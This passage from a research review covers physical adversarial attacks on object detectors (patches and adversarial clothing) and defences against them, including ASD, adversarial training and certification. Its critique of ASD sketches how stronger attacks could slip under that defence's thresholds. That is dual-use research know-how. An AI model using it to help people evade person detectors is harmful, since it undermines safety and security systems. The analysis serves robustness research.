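| NAPGuard | 87.4% | under 0.1% | not run | 0.6% |

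Only adversarial training and FNC were tested against an attack designed for them. The other seven defenses had already failed against a pattern made without taking them into account. The pattern in the last column was made by attacking the undefended, adversarially trained and FNC detectors together.

Adversarial training was by far the strongest defence against non-adaptive patterns. Although the training used only faint whole-image perturbations of up to 4/255, the detector kept an AP of 62.7% against clothes. The training also didn't reduce the detector's ordinary performance, as it did for some AI-image detectors. But when the researchers optimised the pattern against the adversarially trained detector, the detector's AP fell to 6.0%. The adaptive pattern was also more specialised, leaving FNC with an AP of 22.3% and Jedi with 24.2%.

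### The physical test

The researchers printed four of the patterns on fabric and had two actors turn in a circle in front of a camera. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector produced no box that was confident enough and overlapped the person by more than half.

The adversarially trained detector missed the actors in 5.5% of frames when they wore clothes made against the undefended detector, 76.6% when they wore clothes made against adversarial training, and 64.8% when they wore the set made against three detectors. No defence had a lower miss rate against this last set, and FNC missed the actors in 98.4% of frames.

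All the percentages match whole numbers of frames out of 128, so 64.8% is probably 83 frames. Both actors were in their twenties and between 178 and 188 cm tall, so the rates could differ for other people. The gap between 5.5% and 76.6% is too large for such differences to matter much.

SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same rates as the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes. They probably never recognised the clothes as a patch and so removed nothing.

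The digital results did not reliably predict the physical ones. Jedi had the highest AP against the three-detector pattern on rendered images, but it missed the actors in 87.5% of real frames, more often than four of the other defences. The paper attributes Jedi's good digital result to the less realistic rendering. The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern, but from the front they succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

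### Adversarial Spectrum Defense

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, propose a defence against both patches and clothes. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the clothes study. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), relies on the strong local contrasts in adversarial patterns. Like DTS-Det, it uses a wavelet transform, which keeps the location of each contrast, whereas a Fourier transform loses it. ASD works as follows:

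1. Make a greyscale copy of the image and split it into three bands of detail, from differences between neighbouring pixels to differences within blocks of eight pixels.
2. In each band, smooth the strength of the detail over 3 × 3 squares and mark every place where it exceeds a threshold.
3. Blur the original image wherever any band has a mark.
4. Run the object detector on the result.
5. Repeat with no bands, one band and two bands, then merge the boxes from all four runs.

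Several bands are needed because the same shirt has finer detail in the image when its wearer stands further away. Merging the four runs raised AP against a patch from 78.9% to 88.0%.

ASD alone fails if the attacker uses a low-contrast pattern. An ordinary detector with ASD kept an AP of 58.8% against a patch but only 15.9% and 4.7% against two kinds of adversarial clothes. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD with an adversarially trained detector, which resists faint perturbations. They found that patterns that beat the adversarially trained detector had strong contrasts at every scale, which ASD is designed to blur. The table shows AP on Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks. Every row uses adversarial training.

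| Added defence | No attack | Patch on a board | Patch on a T-shirt | Clothes with a repeating pattern | Camouflage clothes | Average of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 33.4% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| ASD | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% | 68.7% |

ASD gains 21.7 points over NAPGuard, the best earlier defence on average. With ASD, AP under attack is still 27 points below the score without an attack, and the camouflage clothes cut AP almost in half.

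With ASD, the average was 56.2% on FCOS, a second object detector, and 57.8% on YOLOv8, a third. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 10.2 points on YOLOv8, but that is over adversarial training alone. The best earlier defence, LGS with adversarial training, averaged 53.1%, so ASD's lead over it was 4.7 points. ASD also increases the time per image on Faster R-CNN from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

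### How strong the attacks on ASD were

Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive attacks on ASD themselves. The first follows the gradient through the blur and the detector. The second penalises strong detail in the pattern. The third keeps every pixel value close to mid-grey, between about 106 and 149, so that ASD's thresholds never trigger. Against a patch, the full defence kept an AP of 90.0%, 88.0% and 92.7% respectively.

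These attacks leave room for stronger ones. The hard threshold that marks places for blurring has no usable gradient, so the gradient-based attack has no information about how to avoid it. The mid-grey attack reduces contrast far more than it needs to, because ASD measures local differences and not the overall range. A pattern could fade evenly from black to white over 24 pixels without triggering any of the published thresholds. ASD also uses a greyscale copy of the image, which hides contrasts between colours of equal brightness. The penalty attack could in principle find such patterns, but it used a single fixed penalty weight.

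Zhang and colleagues prove that a small perturbation always has weak detail. They also argue the converse, that a pattern with weak detail must be a small perturbation, which adversarial training can handle, but this does not follow from their proof. For example, painting a whole coat a single new colour changes its pixels by a large amount but adds detail only at the edges. Wu and colleagues report that customised smooth textures get past LGS, a related defence. Whether such textures would also fool the adversarially trained detector behind ASD is an open question.

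The tests also omit the attack from the earlier clothes paper, which optimised every pixel of the clothing pattern freely. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that no unconstrained attack with clothes exists, so they chose one that needs a repeating pattern and one that needs camouflage colours. The omitted attack left an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with an AP of 6.0%, compared with 29.1% and 39.6% for the attacks in the ASD study. The two studies may have used different versions of the detector, but the omitted attack is the obvious one to try next.

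ASD's physical test can't fill the gap. It used 192 video frames for each of two kinds of clothes, both designed to fool the undefended detector. The full defence had an AP of 100% on both, but adversarial training without ASD already had 99% and 100%.

### Faint attacks on the whole image

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, left out patches because a visible patch and a faint perturbation can't be compared on the same scale. They tested four attacks that change the whole image on seven object detectors, and measured the relative drop in mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over all object classes.

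The strongest attack, OSFD, distorts a detector's internal features. It transferred well to most detectors but poorly to DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the DINOv2 vision model. OSFD images computed against YOLOv3, a CNN-based detector, removed 92.6% of FCOS's mAP, 84.3% of YOLOX's and 27.3% of DINO's. The other three attacks removed less than 5% of DINO's mAP.

Winter and colleagues' results suggest that current attacks transfer poorly to DINO, but do not support their broader conclusion that this is true of transformer-based detectors. OSFD removed about 90% of the mAP of DETR, which uses a transformer on top of CNN features. Mask R-CNN, whose features here came from a small transformer, lost 77.6–85.5% of its mAP to images computed against CNN-based detectors. Images computed against that Mask R-CNN reduced DINO's mAP the most, by 40.2%, although the paper's text gives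 27.3% as the maximum. A surrogate with a similar feature extractor therefore helps the attacker, as it does in RAID. Winter and colleagues did not attack DINO using its own weights, so its worst-case mAP may be much lower than they measured.

Winter and colleagues also compared recipes for adversarial training by fine-tuning YOLOv3 on images from different attacks, including EBAD, which makes the detector mislabel objects. At 50/255, EBAD visibly distorts the image. The table shows mAP.

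| Training images | No attack | OSFD | EBAD at 50/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| EBAD at 50/255 | 68.7% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at 50/255 | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% |

The mixture nearly matched each specialised detector on the attack that detector specialised in, and it lost less than three points on unaltered images. Winter and colleagues attribute this to combining strong attacks with different goals. Replacing some of the attacked images with unaltered ones raised accuracy slightly but reduced robustness much more.

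The test attacks were probably not adaptive. The detector trained on OSFD had a higher mAP on images from one weak attack (73.9%) than on unaltered images (73.5%), which can't happen if the attack finds the worst change. Fine-tuning on unaltered images alone also raised mAP against EBAD at 10/255 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Both results make sense if the researchers computed the test images on the original YOLOv3 and reused them. In that case, the comparison shows which training mixture resists known attacks best, but not how the detectors would do against new attacks computed on their own weights.

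### What a certificate covers

A certificate for an object detector has to cover more than a class label. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) explain in *LipSSD* that a detector produces a varying number of boxes and then discards the low-confidence and overlapping ones, and that an attacker can exploit any of these steps.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) defends against patches that hide objects. It covers everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line, runs an ordinary detector on the rest, repeats this for many lines, and merges the resulting boxes. If one of the covers hides the whole patch, the detector's output on the remaining image can't depend on the patch's pattern. Suppose a person stands between columns 100 and 200 and the patch lies between columns 120 and 150. Covering everything left of column 150 removes the patch, and the detector can still find the person from the right half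 of their body. To certify the person, the defender checks that this works for every place the attacker could put the patch.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker improved certified robustness over earlier work by 10–40 percentage points, a relative improvement of two to six times, and lowered performance on unaltered images by about 1%. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks that use patches within its threat model.

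Adversarial clothes break the assumption behind this method. A cover that removes a whole shirt and pair of trousers also removes most of the person, and may leave the detector only a head and shoes. Certificates for image classifiers weaken in the same way as patches grow. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that earlier voting-based methods couldn't certify a single ImageNet photograph against a patch 96 pixels wide, about a quarter of the image, except with the trivial guarantee that the correct class is among all 1,000.

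Computation is the obstacle to certifying detectors against faint changes to the whole image. Median smoothing, a relative of randomized smoothing, can certify both the position and the class of a box for changes within a given Euclidean distance, but Lébé and colleagues note that it runs the detector 2,000 times per image. At the 22.5 milliseconds per run that Faster R-CNN took in the ASD study, each image would take 45 seconds.

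Exact verification is still limited to small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version of the detector YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network replaces the usual feature extractor. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), gives the detector's input size as 52 × 52 pixels, 1/64 the area of the 416 × 416 images in the clothes and ASD studies. The property to prove is that at least one sufficiently confident box still identifies the same object after any change within the limit.

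In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyze the complete detector, including the step that discards overlapping boxes. They estimate the range of its outputs from a distribution of perturbations, then verify the discarding step over that range. The resulting guarantee that objects won't disappear is probabilistic, so it is weaker than a proof about every possible change.
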